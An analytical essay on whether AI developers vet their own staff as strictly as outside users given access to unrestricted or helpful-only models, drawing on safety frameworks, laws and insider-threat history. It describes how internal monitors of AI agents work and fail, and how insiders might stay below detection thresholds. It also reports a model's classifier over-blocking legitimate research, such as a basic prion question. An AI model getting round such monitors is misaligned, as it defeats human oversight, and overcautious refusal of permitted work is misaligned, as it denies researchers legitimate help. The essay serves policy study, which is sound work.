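Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. For models that could help people make known chemical or biological weapons, the plan includes access controls for trusted users who are exempt from the classifiers, but it doesn't mention exempt staff. The matching recommendation is that a developer should make a strong argument that individuals and small teams won't become much more likely to cause a catastrophe through "product surfaces"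 (apps or services that customers use) or stolen weights. An employee who queries a helpful-only model on an internal service uses neither, so the recommendation leaves out the simplest way for staff to misuse an exemption.

Anthropic addresses malicious staff at a later threshold, for models that automate research. It considers this threshold met if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if the pace of AI progress has doubled for reasons that plausibly include automation. From then on, it recommends that even "malicious employees and other insiders with maximal levels of access" should get no significant help in causing a catastrophe. Anthropic expects this to require an internal usage policy and controls that stop employees and contractors, "up to and including the company's CEO", from getting around it. Developers would also have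 to account for internal tools that are less restricted than their products, such as helpful-only models.

This recommendation is stricter in one respect than the test for outsiders. A company vets outsiders to find out whether they are likely to misuse the model, while the recommendation is designed for the case where an employee already intends to. A company that met it would depend much less on its employees being honest.

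But Anthropic says it "cannot unilaterally and unconditionally commit" to following its own industry-wide recommendations. Its plan for itself at the same threshold includes the "eyes on everything" logging but no internal usage policy.

Anthropic would commit to more in two situations. If it had clear evidence that it alone had, or would soon have, a model past the threshold, it would delay development until it could make a strong argument along the lines it recommends. If every competitor with such a model had strong safety measures, Anthropic would match their overall level of protection. The first looks unlikely while several companies are competing closely, and the second depends on its competitors' actions.

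| Version of the policy | Staff | Exempt outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | Logs of all use of ASL-3 models, kept for at least 30 days and monitored | Vetting, a beneficial use, oversight and monitoring |
| 2.0, October 2024 | Access controls and monitoring | Access controls and monitoring |
| 3.4, July 2026 | Planned logging and analysis of critical AI development | Access controls |

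The reporting rules have a similar gap. If Anthropic determines that a model it uses internally poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research, it must publish an analysis within 30 days. For chemical and biological weapons, only a public release can trigger this duty. Anthropic could therefore let staff use a model that was much better at biology, with no classifiers, and not have to publish an analysis of the weapons risk. It could still choose to cover the model in its regular risk reports.

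The policy does show that Anthropic grades its staff by clearance. Since July 2026 it has had to share unredacted risk reports with at least 200 employees, while everyone with regular clearance gets a version with minimal redactions. Anthropic made this change because some information had become too sensitive to share with the whole of a growing company. It hasn't said publicly whether staff also need a higher clearance to use a helpful-only model. The outside review it commissions about once a year might not cover this either, because the reviewers check whether Anthropic followed the policy's main procedures, and the policy has none for staff exemptions.

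### OpenAI's rules before the Critical level

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels of dangerous capability, High and Critical. When a model reaches High in biology, OpenAI must have safeguards against misuse before it deploys the model externally. When a model reaches High in cybersecurity, OpenAI must also have safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal deployment. Neither rule requires safeguards against misuse by staff.

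OpenAI's staff must log in with more than one form of identification and use devices that the company manages. OpenAI limits their access to what each job requires, logs it and reviews it regularly, and may require further approval for some models. The job-based limit is a form of justification, similar to Anthropic's requirement that outsiders show a legitimate business need. OpenAI hasn't said publicly how strictly it applies this limit to helpful-only models.

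In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced a second framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets new legal requirements. A short passage on insider threats describes employees and contractors as "screened and subject to regular training". OpenAI also monitors for unusual activity and requires more than one person's approval for access to unreleased weights.

OpenAI has therefore partly documented screening, login security and approval by another person for its own staff, although its guide for Daybreak customers leaves all of this out. Including contractors is useful, given what happened at Anthropic's vendors. But OpenAI doesn't explain what the screening consists of or whether it is repeated, so it could be a single check at hiring. OpenAI also doesn't say whether employees must pass anything further before using a helpful-only model.

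### What the Critical rating changed

While OpenAI develops a Critical model, its safeguards must be robust to "malicious actors (either internal or external)". The same requirement therefore covers employees and outsiders, but it does not necessarily set the same test for both.

OpenAI's framework lists three arguments the company could use to show that malicious people won't cause severe harm with a model. It could argue that the model refuses dangerous requests even when users try to trick it, that monitoring catches misuse before it does too much damage, or that OpenAI has good reason to trust everyone who has access. A helpful-only model is built not to refuse, so when an employee uses one, OpenAI would have to rely on monitoring, trust or both. The framework's examples of how to establish trust include identity checks and existing customer relationships, which are mostly ways of vetting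 outsiders.

In April 2025 OpenAI expected to update the framework before it had a Critical model. On 7 August 2026 it announced that it couldn't rule out a Critical rating for Astra. Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) still described changes to the framework as future work. OpenAI confirmed the rating on 1 September. At the end of that month, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said the company was still working on a framework for the safety documents it wants to require during training. The rating therefore seems to have come before the expected update.

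The 2025 framework also required OpenAI to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks after its models broke into Hugging Face, and it delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. It also paused internal work with Astra that didn't meet its new security rules, as OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) describes. Smaller training runs continued under stricter controls. OpenAI has described the safeguards it chose for Astra, but it doesn't appear to have published a Critical standard for staff access that outsiders could use to judge them.

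OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives the fullest account of what changed inside the company. Together with the August announcements, it describes five main measures.

| Measure for internal use of Astra | What it tests or limits |
|---|---|
| An alignment evaluation before internal use | How the model behaves |
| A restricted first rollout before staff could use it more widely as a coding agent | Who could use the model, or for what |
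| Encryption and tighter access controls for saved copies of the model | Who can reach the weights |
| Isolated environments with restricted networks and tools | What an agent can affect |
| Monitoring of all use with tools | What an agent does |

Only the second and third measures could involve a judgment about an employee. OpenAI hasn't published how it chose the first users. It may have required a strong research reason or simply started with the team that built the model. Outsiders also got access to Astra's advanced cyber abilities in stages, starting with a small group of testers and then the Daybreak Blue customers. The conditions for Blue are public, so outsiders know what they must do to join the second stage, but there are no equivalent public conditions for staff.

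The monitoring probably does most to limit misuse by staff. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity and pass suspicious cases to slower, more thorough AI investigators. These look for unauthorised access, data theft, destruction and attempts to defeat safeguards. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of the system finding something concerning. For the most serious alerts, the people on call are expected to pause the activity unless they establish within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. OpenAI estimates the monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers.

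Like Anthropic's monitoring of agents, this system has a fair chance of catching an employee who uses an agent for an attack. But an employee who only wanted written instructions for making a weapon wouldn't need the model to use tools, so the requirement to monitor all use of Astra with tools wouldn't cover her. The emphasis on tools makes sense because the Critical rating was for cybersecurity, but the new monitoring gives OpenAI less assurance about an employee who misuses the model for biology.

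OpenAI's own explanations also focus more on the model than on malicious staff. On 1 September OpenAI wrote that it had to address two dangers from a model like Astra during development: malicious people and unauthorised actions by the model. It added that the second danger exists in internal development as well as external deployment, but did not say this about the first. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, makes the same division in its headings, with alignment tests and close monitoring under internal deployment and protection against misuse under external deployment. OpenAI has an insider-risk program, which may cover misuse of models by staff, but the system card mentions it only in a short passage on protecting customer data, weights and infrastructure.

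In one case, OpenAI's published rules for its own work were stricter than those for outsiders. In August, it evidently considered the danger serious enough to pause internal work that didn't meet its new security requirements. It promised outside testers "recommended security controls" for risky evaluations, though its contracts may well make those controls mandatory.

### Other developers

Under Meta's February 2025 framework, only a core research team could use a model that reached the "high" risk level, and only a small number of experts could use one that reached the "critical" level. Limiting the number of staff with access reduces the group's total risk even if Meta learns nothing new about each person. But it doesn't show that the experts are trustworthy, and a small team trained in virology could be more dangerous than a large team without that training.

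In September 2025, Google DeepMind extended its safety reviews to large-scale internal deployments of models that could greatly speed up AI research. These reviews cover the model and how the company uses it, not individual employees. xAI told the Future of Life Institute in July 2025 that it had no formal risk management requirements for internal deployment. These companies may have changed their rules since.

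METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) is a template written from the viewpoint of a hypothetical developer, so it could easily be mistaken for a real company's policy. METR notes that the template doesn't necessarily represent its view of an ideal framework. It is still informative because METR based it mainly on the EU's Code of Practice and released it for anyone to use.

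In the template, the developer checks customers' identities before they can use advanced cyber or biological capabilities. The steps before internal deployment mostly concern sabotage by AI systems, and include limited permissions for agents and human oversight of important decisions. Separate measures cover insider threats to the weights. But the sections on cyberattacks and weapons contain no identity or purpose check for an employee who wants to use the same capabilities. A company that copied the template would treat customers and staff differently, in roughly the same way as OpenAI.

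### What the laws require

No law in California, New York or the EU requires a company to run a trusted-access program. The companies themselves devised the test for outsiders, so regulators have no legal test to extend to staff. The laws do require companies to assess the risks of internal use and, in some cases, to report them, but duties to vet the people who use a model are much rarer.

Since January 2026, California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has required the largest developers to publish and follow a safety framework. They must explain how they manage catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight, and how they protect unreleased weights from people inside and outside the company. They must also regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of internal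 use. A company could meet these requirements and still let staff use a helpful-only model without further vetting.

OpenAI seems to read the duty on internal use narrowly. It applies its legal framework to internally deployed models only "in some cases", and only for risks from circumventing oversight. The statute gives those risks as one example of the risks from internal use, and misuse by an employee would be another. OpenAI says its two frameworks together describe its practices, so the Preparedness Framework's reference to internal malicious actors may partly cover employee misuse.

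SB 53 could still matter for vetting, because a developer must comply with the framework it publishes and the state attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. OpenAI says in its published framework that it screens employees and contractors, so California would have grounds to act if it didn't screen them. The state can therefore enforce a staff test that a company has set for itself, even though the law doesn't prescribe one. This also gives companies a reason to keep their promises vague, since it is harder to prove that a company broke a promise of "screening" than a promise of a background check every two years. Anthropic keeps its SB 53 commitments in separate compliance documents, so California could hold it to more than its Responsible Scaling Policy.

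New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. It largely follows California's approach and requires developers to report serious safety incidents within 72 hours. Such a report could reveal that an employee had misused a model, but only after it happened.

The EU comes closest to requiring companies to vet staff. Under the AI Act, providers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce serious risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. The Act's Code of Practice is voluntary, but companies can follow it to show that they comply. It calls for background checks on employees and contractors who can read or change unreleased weights or might reasonably gain that ability, and on those with access to the systems that control access to the weights. OpenAI's short passage on screening, training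 and isolating models matches the Code's measures against insider threats quite closely.

These background checks depend on access to a model's weights. An employee who trains a helpful-only model would need one, but a colleague who only sends it questions might not, even though he could get the same dangerous answers. The Code's rule makes sense for preventing theft, but it can miss employees who could misuse the model.

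American rules on dangerous pathogens are an example of a legal duty to vet users. The FBI must carry out a security risk assessment of each person before they may handle the pathogens and toxins on the government's select-agent list, whether they are a long-serving employee of the laboratory or a visitor. A similar rule for AI would apply to everyone with access to a helpful-only model, including the company's own staff.

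### Standards and proposals still to come

The United States may soon have federal standards that cover internal access. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had voluntarily agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, but "internal controls" could mean anything from model testing to financial approvals. If the standards did cover exemptions, an auditor could sample employees who use helpful-only models and check who approved each person's access, for what reason and until when. That would test whether a company follows its rules for staff without publicly revealing how it screens them.

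The IAPS proposal would only require companies to report indicators of insider threat to regulators, so a company that vetted its staff badly could still comply by reporting accurately. Regulators could learn a lot from the number of people with exemptions, the share of their use that the company monitors, and the results of tests in which trusted employees imitate misuse. They would learn much less from a count of known incidents, because a company that doesn't monitor its staff will usually have none to report.

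## Whether employees are a lower risk than vetted outsiders

A company can offer four reasons for checking its own staff less strictly than its customers. It knows its employees better than it can know any applicant. It can monitor them on its own systems and punish them if they misuse a model. It has relatively few of them. Finally, some of them could run the model without its safeguards even if the rules forbade it, so a classifier adds little protection against them.

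Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI appears to have published this argument in full. An Anthropic employee gave part of it on the forum LessWrong, in a discussion under a post by Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum. The employee thought extra security against people with authorised access has fairly limited benefits, because a company already has selfish reasons to keep that group small and vetted. This is plausible for trade secrets, where the company bears most of the loss. But if an employee used a model to help make a weapon, most victims would be outside the company, so self-interest alone would probably lead the company to spend too little on prevention.

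### What an employer knows

An employer usually has far more information about an employee than a trusted-access program has about an applicant. The employer has interviewed her, perhaps spoken to her former colleagues, and seen her almost every day. A reviewer at OpenAI may have only a form and the result of an identity check.

However, most of what an employer knows about an employee concerns her work. Interviewers assess whether she can do the job, and an ordinary background check covers her identity, previous jobs and any criminal record. None of this reveals much about whether she would help somebody make a weapon. The test for outsiders addresses that risk more directly, since Anthropic and OpenAI both consider what an applicant wants to do with the model.

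Hiring checks can even fail to establish who somebody is. In July 2024 KnowBe4, which trains other companies' staff in security, disclosed that it had hired a North Korean impostor as a software engineer for its internal AI team. He got through four video interviews, and his background check came back clean because he had stolen a real American's identity.

Hiring would have to reduce the risk of misuse a lot to make up for weak controls. In the invented example, the controls on staff were weaker, so staff had to be one-fifth as likely as outsiders to attempt misuse. If the two groups started out equally likely to attempt it, hiring would have to screen out four in five of the people who would later try.

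No known test of character comes close to that, and any such test would be hard to use because the event is so rare. A test that wrongly flagged only 1% of honest people would flag about 20 of 2,000 employees, while the example's rate implies one real attempt every 50 years. Managers would soon stop taking the flags seriously.

A defender of the argument can reply that the employer doesn't have to predict a new hire's behavior, because it can keep observing her. Colleagues may notice that she has become angry or secretive, or has money she can't explain, and an outside program would rarely learn such things. This is the best version of the claim that employers know their staff, and biology offers some evidence of how far to rely on it.

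### Screening for dangerous pathogens

In the United States, the Public Health Security and Bioterrorism Preparedness and Response Act of 2002 requires the FBI to do a security risk assessment of everyone who wants access to select agents, which include the most dangerous pathogens. Laboratories therefore don't decide for themselves which of their staff can be trusted with them. Each person gives fingerprints, and the FBI searches criminal, immigration and terrorism records.

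The law bars several groups outright, including fugitives, unlawful drug users, people convicted of a crime punishable by more than a year in prison, and people whom a court has committed to a mental institution. Approval lasts at most three years, after which the FBI must repeat the assessment.

Under the Select Agent Regulations, a person has access to a select agent if she possesses it or can gain possession of it, so a technician who can open a freezer where one is stored needs approval even if she never works with it.

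The FBI mostly looks for disqualifying facts, so a person with a clean record will probably pass whatever her intentions. Since the rules were revised in 2012, laboratories that hold the most dangerous agents, known as Tier 1, have also had to judge each person's suitability before giving access. They must keep assessing people afterwards and have a procedure for colleagues to report concerns. The system uses the employer's knowledge as well as the government's check.

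The 2001 anthrax letters are the best-known reason to doubt that an employer's knowledge of its staff is enough. That September and October, somebody posted anthrax spores to news organisations and two US senators. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. The US Department of Justice's *Amerithrax Investigative Summary* (2010) concluded that Bruce Ivins had sent the letters and had acted alone. Ivins was a microbiologist who had worked for two decades at the Army's infectious disease laboratory at Fort Detrick in Maryland. He killed himself in July 2008, before prosecutors charged him.

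If the Department was right, the Army had known the attacker and trusted him with the bacteria for about twenty years. Ivins had also helped the FBI with its scientific work on the letters. A panel of behavioural experts reviewed his psychiatric records and concluded that his history would have disqualified him from a security clearance if the Army had known about it. The FBI's assessments didn't exist in 2001, but Ivins kept working with anthrax for several years after they began, so he presumably passed one.

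There are serious doubts about whether Ivins was responsible. He never stood trial, and some of his colleagues didn't believe he was guilty. The FBI's genetic analysis linked the spores to a flask in his care, but other people could also get material from it. In 2011 a committee of the US National Research Council found that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the spores came from. In 2014 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, criticised the validation and statistics behind the genetic tests. The FBI also relied on circumstantial evidence, such as the hours Ivins spent alone in the laboratory at night.

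Investigators had earlier focused on another former government scientist, Steven Hatfill. The government later cleared him and agreed to a settlement worth about $5.8 million. The FBI spent years suspecting the wrong scientist despite a large investigation, and critics think it may have been wrong about the other one too, even though employers and colleagues knew both of them well.

One crime also can't establish how often insiders attack. Thousands of Americans have worked with dangerous pathogens, so laboratory staff could be extremely safe on average even with one suspected attacker among them. If Ivins was guilty, the case does suggest that knowing someone for a long time can fail completely as a safeguard.

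The comparison with AI has other limits. Ivins had the bacteria, the equipment and the skill to prepare the bacteria, while a person with an unrestricted model gets only information and would still need the materials, equipment and skill. A company can also record every question an employee asks and cut off her access at once, whereas a laboratory can't easily detect the theft of a few cells, which a thief could grow into many more. Some of these differences favour lighter screening for AI staff, but only if the company keeps the records.

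### Watching and punishing staff

KnowBe4 caught its impostor because he was working on a company laptop. He began loading malicious software as soon as the laptop arrived, and the security team noticed and contained it within about half an hour. A trusted-access program would have had much less evidence, because it can monitor what a customer asks a model but not other activity on the customer's computer.

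This advantage depends on whether the company actually monitors its staff. Anthropic reported in February 2026 that a fairly small minority of employees had opted out of Claude Code monitoring, some because they worked with user data that required privacy protections the monitor couldn't yet provide. According to an account Mowshowitz quotes, in August Anthropic still excluded some non-coding use from its automated monitoring, though it logged most of that use. Anthropic also acknowledged that there were simple ways to disable the monitoring.

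Asking a helpful-only model about pathogens would be non-coding use, so such exchanges may have been among those that no monitor examined. It is also unclear how well the monitors would detect such misuse. In an early test, the first stage of Anthropic's monitoring caught 91% of 187 artificial examples of subtle attacks by AI agents, but Anthropic hasn't published a comparable figure for misuse by people. The later filter cuts false alarms by a factor of about 185, but Mowshowitz reports that in two cases it also removed most of the true positives.

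An employee may also know what the company's security tools look for. According to the US indictment of Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, he copied confidential material about the company's AI systems into a notes application on his work laptop, converted the notes into PDF files and uploaded them to a personal account. Prosecutors alleged that he took more than 500 files over about a year, and that this method helped him avoid immediate detection. The case concerned trade secrets rather than misuse of a model, but the alleged copying took place on the kind of company system that is supposed to make staff easier to watch.

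Researchers have found the same problem in nuclear security, where controls are much stricter. In *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* (2014), Matthew Bunn and Scott Sagan reviewed past failures in nuclear facilities and other high-security organisations. They warn against assuming that background checks solve the problem, that managers will recognise warning signs or that staff follow the security rules. They add that insiders often know the defences and how to get around them.

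In 1992 Leonid Smirnov, who worked at a Russian nuclear plant, stole about 1.5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium in many small amounts. He knew how much material the plant wrote off as normal losses, and kept his thefts below that level. The plant didn't notice, and the police caught him by chance when they arrested acquaintances of his for a different theft. If an AI company reviews only a sample of its staff's exchanges with a model, or only those above some level of suspicion, an employee who knows this could avoid detection in a similar way.

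Bunn and Sagan's cases can't show how often controls on insiders fail, because they deliberately collected failures and nobody knows how many attempts the same controls prevented. The cases are mainly useful as a list of assumptions to test. For instance, a company could check whether managers act on a warning about a well-liked researcher, or whether an employee can turn off monitoring without being questioned.

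Punishment deters most employees, who could lose a good salary, valuable shares and their career. An exempt customer may also lose her job if her employer finds out, and both she and the AI company's employee could go to prison. The difference is probably largest for minor misuse, where an AI company can dismiss its own employee but can only suspend a customer's account. These punishments are unlikely to deter someone prepared to kill a large number of people.

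The threat of dismissal also gives little protection when the employee is not acting freely. A foreign government might threaten her relatives, or a criminal might steal her login and use the model in her name, however trustworthy she is. In the discussion under Habryka's post, another commenter doubted that Anthropic could keep out organised criminals without protecting against insiders who have access to the weights, because hackers commonly get in by taking over an insider's account.

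Anthropic requires hardware keys and approved laptops for its most sensitive systems, which should make account theft considerably harder than it is at many customers. That is a reason to think staff accounts are better protected, but it doesn't justify monitoring staff less, because monitoring is how the company would notice a thief who got through.

### A small group with wide access

Having few exempt staff lowers the total risk they pose, but it doesn't make an individual employee safer than a customer. The number may not be small, either. Anthropic and OpenAI haven't published how many of their staff are exempt, and a company that gave every technical employee a helpful-only model could easily have more exempt staff than some programs have exempt outsiders.

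Employees may also do more damage per attempt. They have access to stronger models, and some know things the company has good reason to keep secret. An engineer who builds a biological classifier knows which questions it blocks, and so which information the company considers most useful for a weapon. A member of the security team knows which activity sets off an alarm. Customers usually learn about the safeguards from the outside.

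The Japanese religious group Aum Shinrikyo shows how much access and knowledge can matter. It had money, trained scientists and a clear wish to kill. In 1993 it sprayed anthrax bacteria over a district of Tokyo, but nobody is known to have fallen ill, at least partly because the group had used a harmless vaccine strain. The 2001 anthrax letters contained far less material and killed five people. A few insiders with the right strain can therefore be more dangerous than a much larger group of motivated outsiders.

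The argument that experts gain less from a model, because they already know much of what it would tell them, covers only some staff. It applies to virologists, but most people at an AI company are engineers and other staff with no training in biological weapons. In biology, they are closer to the novices whose plans improved so much in Anthropic's uplift trial. Many of them are already skilled in computer security, and the model would add speed and scale to skills they can use on the company's own network.

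### Staff who could run the model anyway

The last part of the argument is strongest for engineers who handle a model's weights. They can load the weights on a company machine, run the model without its classifier and train it further to remove its refusals. Anthropic's 2025 policy treats this as probably easy, and warns that safeguards may not withstand testing if untrusted users can retrain a model without supervision.

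A classifier on the internal chat service wouldn't stop an engineer with access to the model weights from misusing the model, because she can run it without the classifier. An extra application form for a helpful-only model wouldn't stop her either. Vetting her before she gets access to the weights, and closely supervising what she does with them, would be much more effective.

Most employees, such as salespeople, lawyers and policy researchers, have no way to load the weights, and many researchers don't need one. In 2024 Anthropic planned to give researchers good tools that work without direct access to the weights. It also planned to remove standing high-level access to weights and to grant temporary access only with a hardware key, a justification and a colleague's approval. The better such a plan works, the fewer people this part of the argument covers, so a company can't consistently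 claim both that it restricts its weights tightly and that its staff could all run the model anyway.

A classifier has some use even against engineers who can get around it. To do so, they have to break the rules deliberately, by starting a job on a cluster or retraining a model without permission, and both acts are unusual enough that someone could detect them. Anthropic's plan included fake model weights as bait, since nobody has a legitimate reason to touch them. An engineer who could get dangerous answers in an ordinary chat window would leave no such sign.

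Anthropic seems to accept that the engineers' power is itself a danger. For models that automate research, it recommends that developers account for "the possibility of unauthorized modification of models" by insiders. So an engineer's ability to bypass a safeguard is a reason for stricter controls on her, even if it is also a reason to skip that particular safeguard.

### The insiders Anthropic excludes

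On 14 May 2025 Anthropic narrowed the range of insider threats covered by its ASL-3 Security Standard, its stronger standard for protecting model weights. The standard had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", such as an employee working for a foreign intelligence service. Anthropic amended a footnote to exclude all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. As a result, the standard no longer covered an engineer with access to the weights who decided to steal them for her own reasons.

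Anthropic described this as a minor revision. Eight days later it activated the standard for the first time, with the release of Claude Opus 4. Given the timing, Anthropic may have lowered the requirement because it couldn't meet it. A kinder explanation is that it had looked closely at the requirement for the first time and realised which threats mattered. The Anthropic employee in the LessWrong discussion was mainly concerned about individual terrorists and small groups at this level of capability, and thought that stopping most opportunistic attackers was enough to contain that threat.

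The policy excludes hostile states on the grounds that the model should not meaningfully increase their ability to do harm, presumably because they have experts of their own. This reasoning applies less clearly to insiders. A lone engineer has no such resources and could gain as much from the model as any other individual. Anthropic's other reason for excluding insiders, that few employees could steal the weights, depends on the group being as small as the company thinks.

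The dispute was about the size of that group. The policy defines sophisticated insiders by access to "systems that process model weights". Amazon, Google and Microsoft run Claude in their data centres, so some of their staff can presumably get near such systems. Habryka had argued that Anthropic promised protection against corporate espionage teams, and that these three companies could have such teams. He argued that Anthropic probably couldn't stop one that had an executive's backing and physical access to the machines. He considered an attempt unlikely and put the chance at something like 6% in the following year.

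Anthropic's employee replied that the May footnote already put this threat out of scope, which implies that people at the cloud companies can count as insiders. Habryka thought an ordinary reader would take "insiders" to mean Anthropic's employees and perhaps its contractors. He estimated that the broad reading covered 2,000 to 3,000 people. He and the people he had asked had expected 50 to 100.

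The employee then said he meant people with authorised access to the weights, most of whom work at Anthropic. He doubted that thousands of people at its partners had such access. He wasn't sure why the footnote used broader words, and said he would push for a clearer version. Anthropic's February 2026 report repeated the definition in essentially the same words.

Whether a cloud company's staff could take the weights is a separate technical question, which the discussion didn't settle. Another participant pointed out that Amazon has designed its servers so that no employee can read a customer's data, and that an outside security firm had found no gaps in that claim. Habryka answered that attackers with unlimited physical access have a long record of defeating such protections. An earlier Anthropic paper on protecting models inside data centres also recommends measures that, in his view, most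 data centres lack.

Both readings of the footnote raise problems for the claim that insiders are low-risk. On the broad reading, the excluded group may not be small, and it includes people whom Anthropic didn't hire, doesn't observe and can't dismiss, much like the vendors' workers who used its feedback platforms. On the narrow reading, the group is smaller and better known, but Anthropic has then promised to stop everyone else at the cloud companies, which Habryka doubts it can do.

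Anthropic still has checks on these people despite the exclusion. Its two-person approval, hourly logins and limits on moving large files would stop or slow some thefts, but outsiders can't judge how close these controls come to stopping a determined insider. rud.is notes that Anthropic's August report redacts the caveats on six of the ten security controls it lists, without identifying which six.

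The standard concerns only the theft of weights, but the exclusion shows how much Anthropic relies on trust in its staff. If Anthropic misjudges an employee with access to the weights, its security may not be enough to stop her, whereas its monitoring may still catch misuse by an exempt commercial customer it misjudged.

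## Whether research needs and fairness justify separate rules

Even if staff and outsiders were equally trustworthy, there could be reasons to give staff their own rules. For example, employees may need faster access than customers because they do different work. But outsiders could object to a company alone deciding which of its employees use a model without safeguards, even if it could show that its staff were safer.

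### What safety teams need

Somebody has to use each new model before it has full protection, to test its abilities and build its classifier. At that stage, there may be no classifier to exempt anyone from. A company that required everyone to use new models with safeguards on couldn't develop those safeguards.

This work also has to fit into a short period. IAPS reports that Mythos Preview was available inside Anthropic for at least six weeks before the company announced it. If each application took two weeks to review, a tester who applied on the first day would lose a third of those six weeks. The review might keep out a dishonest tester, but the delay could leave a weakness undiscovered.

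A tester's needs can also change from day to day. A red-teamer who finds that a jailbreak works on chemistry questions will want to try it on biology the next day, but if her permission covers only chemistry, she has to apply again. An exempt drug company usually knows much further ahead what it will be working on.

Criteria written for customers also don't fit a red-teamer well. In a passage quoted in the discussion under the LessWrong post *Model access for third parties*, Anthropic says that a successful attack on any Project Glasswing partner's software could be catastrophic. For most partners, it estimates that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. A red-teamer could never meet that criterion, whether she worked for Anthropic or a university.

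These are good reasons to give red-teamers, capability testers and classifier builders fast and broad access. They don't apply to the rest of the company, so they can't justify a general exemption for staff.

They also apply to some outsiders, perhaps more strongly. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that AISI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5. A two-week review would have taken longer than the evaluation.

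A company could meet these needs under a single standard by approving roles in advance. The head of a red team would apply once for a biology red-teamer role, explaining why the work needs a helpful-only model and which subjects it covers. The company would vet people when they took up the role, and they could then use every new model from its first day. If they needed something outside the role, a colleague could grant access immediately and a reviewer could check the reason the next day. Many hospitals have a similar rule for restricted patient records, which a doctor can open in an emergency and justify afterwards.

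*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) recommends a similar system for the most advanced internal models. A company would set out who can use these models and under what conditions, with levels of access based on necessity and possibly security clearance. A new board and a new team would supervise these decisions and enforce the rules.

One weakness of standing approval is that people may keep their access after they stop needing it. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) lists "access persistence" among seven security risks of letting outside evaluators use a model, and includes a time limit among the principles behind its proposed controls. An employee who moves from the red team to marketing poses the same problem, and an end date would help there too.

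With these additions, research need supports a faster route for people who test models constantly, but not a separate one for employees, since METR or AISI could also hold a standing approval.

### How hard outsiders find it to get access

The evidence from 2025 and 2026 suggests that outside evaluators can get unrestricted models, but only briefly and when the developer chooses. OpenAI reported in its answers to the Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) that the highest levels of access it had given evaluators included models with filters disabled and helpful-only models. The longest continuous period of access was between two and three weeks. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* also describes organisations testing cyber and biological capabilities both with and without safeguards. During their weeks of access, some outside evaluators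 may have had the same model as OpenAI's own testers.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) finds that access still depends on the developer's discretion and has rarely begun more than a few weeks before launch. The EU's Code of Practice calls for evaluators to have adequate access, including, where appropriate, access to the version of a model with the fewest safeguards. But Charnock and colleagues point out that the Code doesn't specify what "appropriate" access means in practice.

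Researchers who want to use a model for their own work have fewer options than those who evaluate it for the developer. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Supporting External Safety Research* (2025), Anthropic's program for outside safety researchers offers $1,000 or more in credit, but the company's standard usage policies still apply. Anthropic also gave one outside researcher, Ryan Greenblatt of the nonprofit Redwood Research, the same access as an employee. This shows that the company can give outsiders such access when it wants to, but a single case is not a program that others could apply to.

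*Model access for third parties*, written in mid-2026, argues that the gap in model access between insiders and outside safety researchers may become very large. Its author doubted that safeguards would contribute much to the gap, having seen no safety researchers complain that refusals blocked their work. Several then complained in the comments, including one who wrote that cyber safeguards had been "a huge issue" for control research, which looks for ways to use AI safely even if it tries to cause harm. Another, from the research nonprofit Forethought, had used Fable for about five days, mostly to review documents and think through strategy, and said it blocked the work reasonably often.

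These comments come from a few people, and some date from Fable's first weeks. One commenter had done a lot of work on the internal workings of small models and had never been blocked. Silicon Canals reported that at launch, Fable sent even the question of what a prion is to a weaker model. In August, according to The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’*, Anthropic rewrote the rules that separate allowed from blocked biology and retrained the classifier, but questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model.

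*Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress* (2026) states that access to unfiltered models "remains limited to large corporations". This is too strong, given the access that OpenAI's evaluators and AISI have had, but it is fairly close to the truth for scientists who want to use a model in their research. The only large commercial grant that Anthropic has described went to a life sciences company.

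Employees on a safety team may be able to both test an unrestricted model and use it to speed up their research. Outside safety researchers can sometimes test one, but they seem much less likely to be able to use one for their own projects. This difference will matter more as models do a larger share of research.

### A company that judges its own staff

A company has a reason to be lenient with its employees, because it gains when they work faster and bears only part of the harm from misuse. It has a reason to be stricter with outside researchers, because reviewing their applications takes time and they may publish something embarrassing. The company may not act on either interest, but a customer cannot tell whether an employee with an equally good case would have been refused.

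Researchers raised this concern before the current programs existed. Harrington and Vermeulen (2024), in *External researcher access to closed foundation models*, found that developers' control over access let them favour research that matched their own priorities or threatened their business less. Developers could also suspend researchers' accounts for tests that broke the terms of service, and few had an adequate appeals process, whereas an employee would have her manager's permission to run the same tests.

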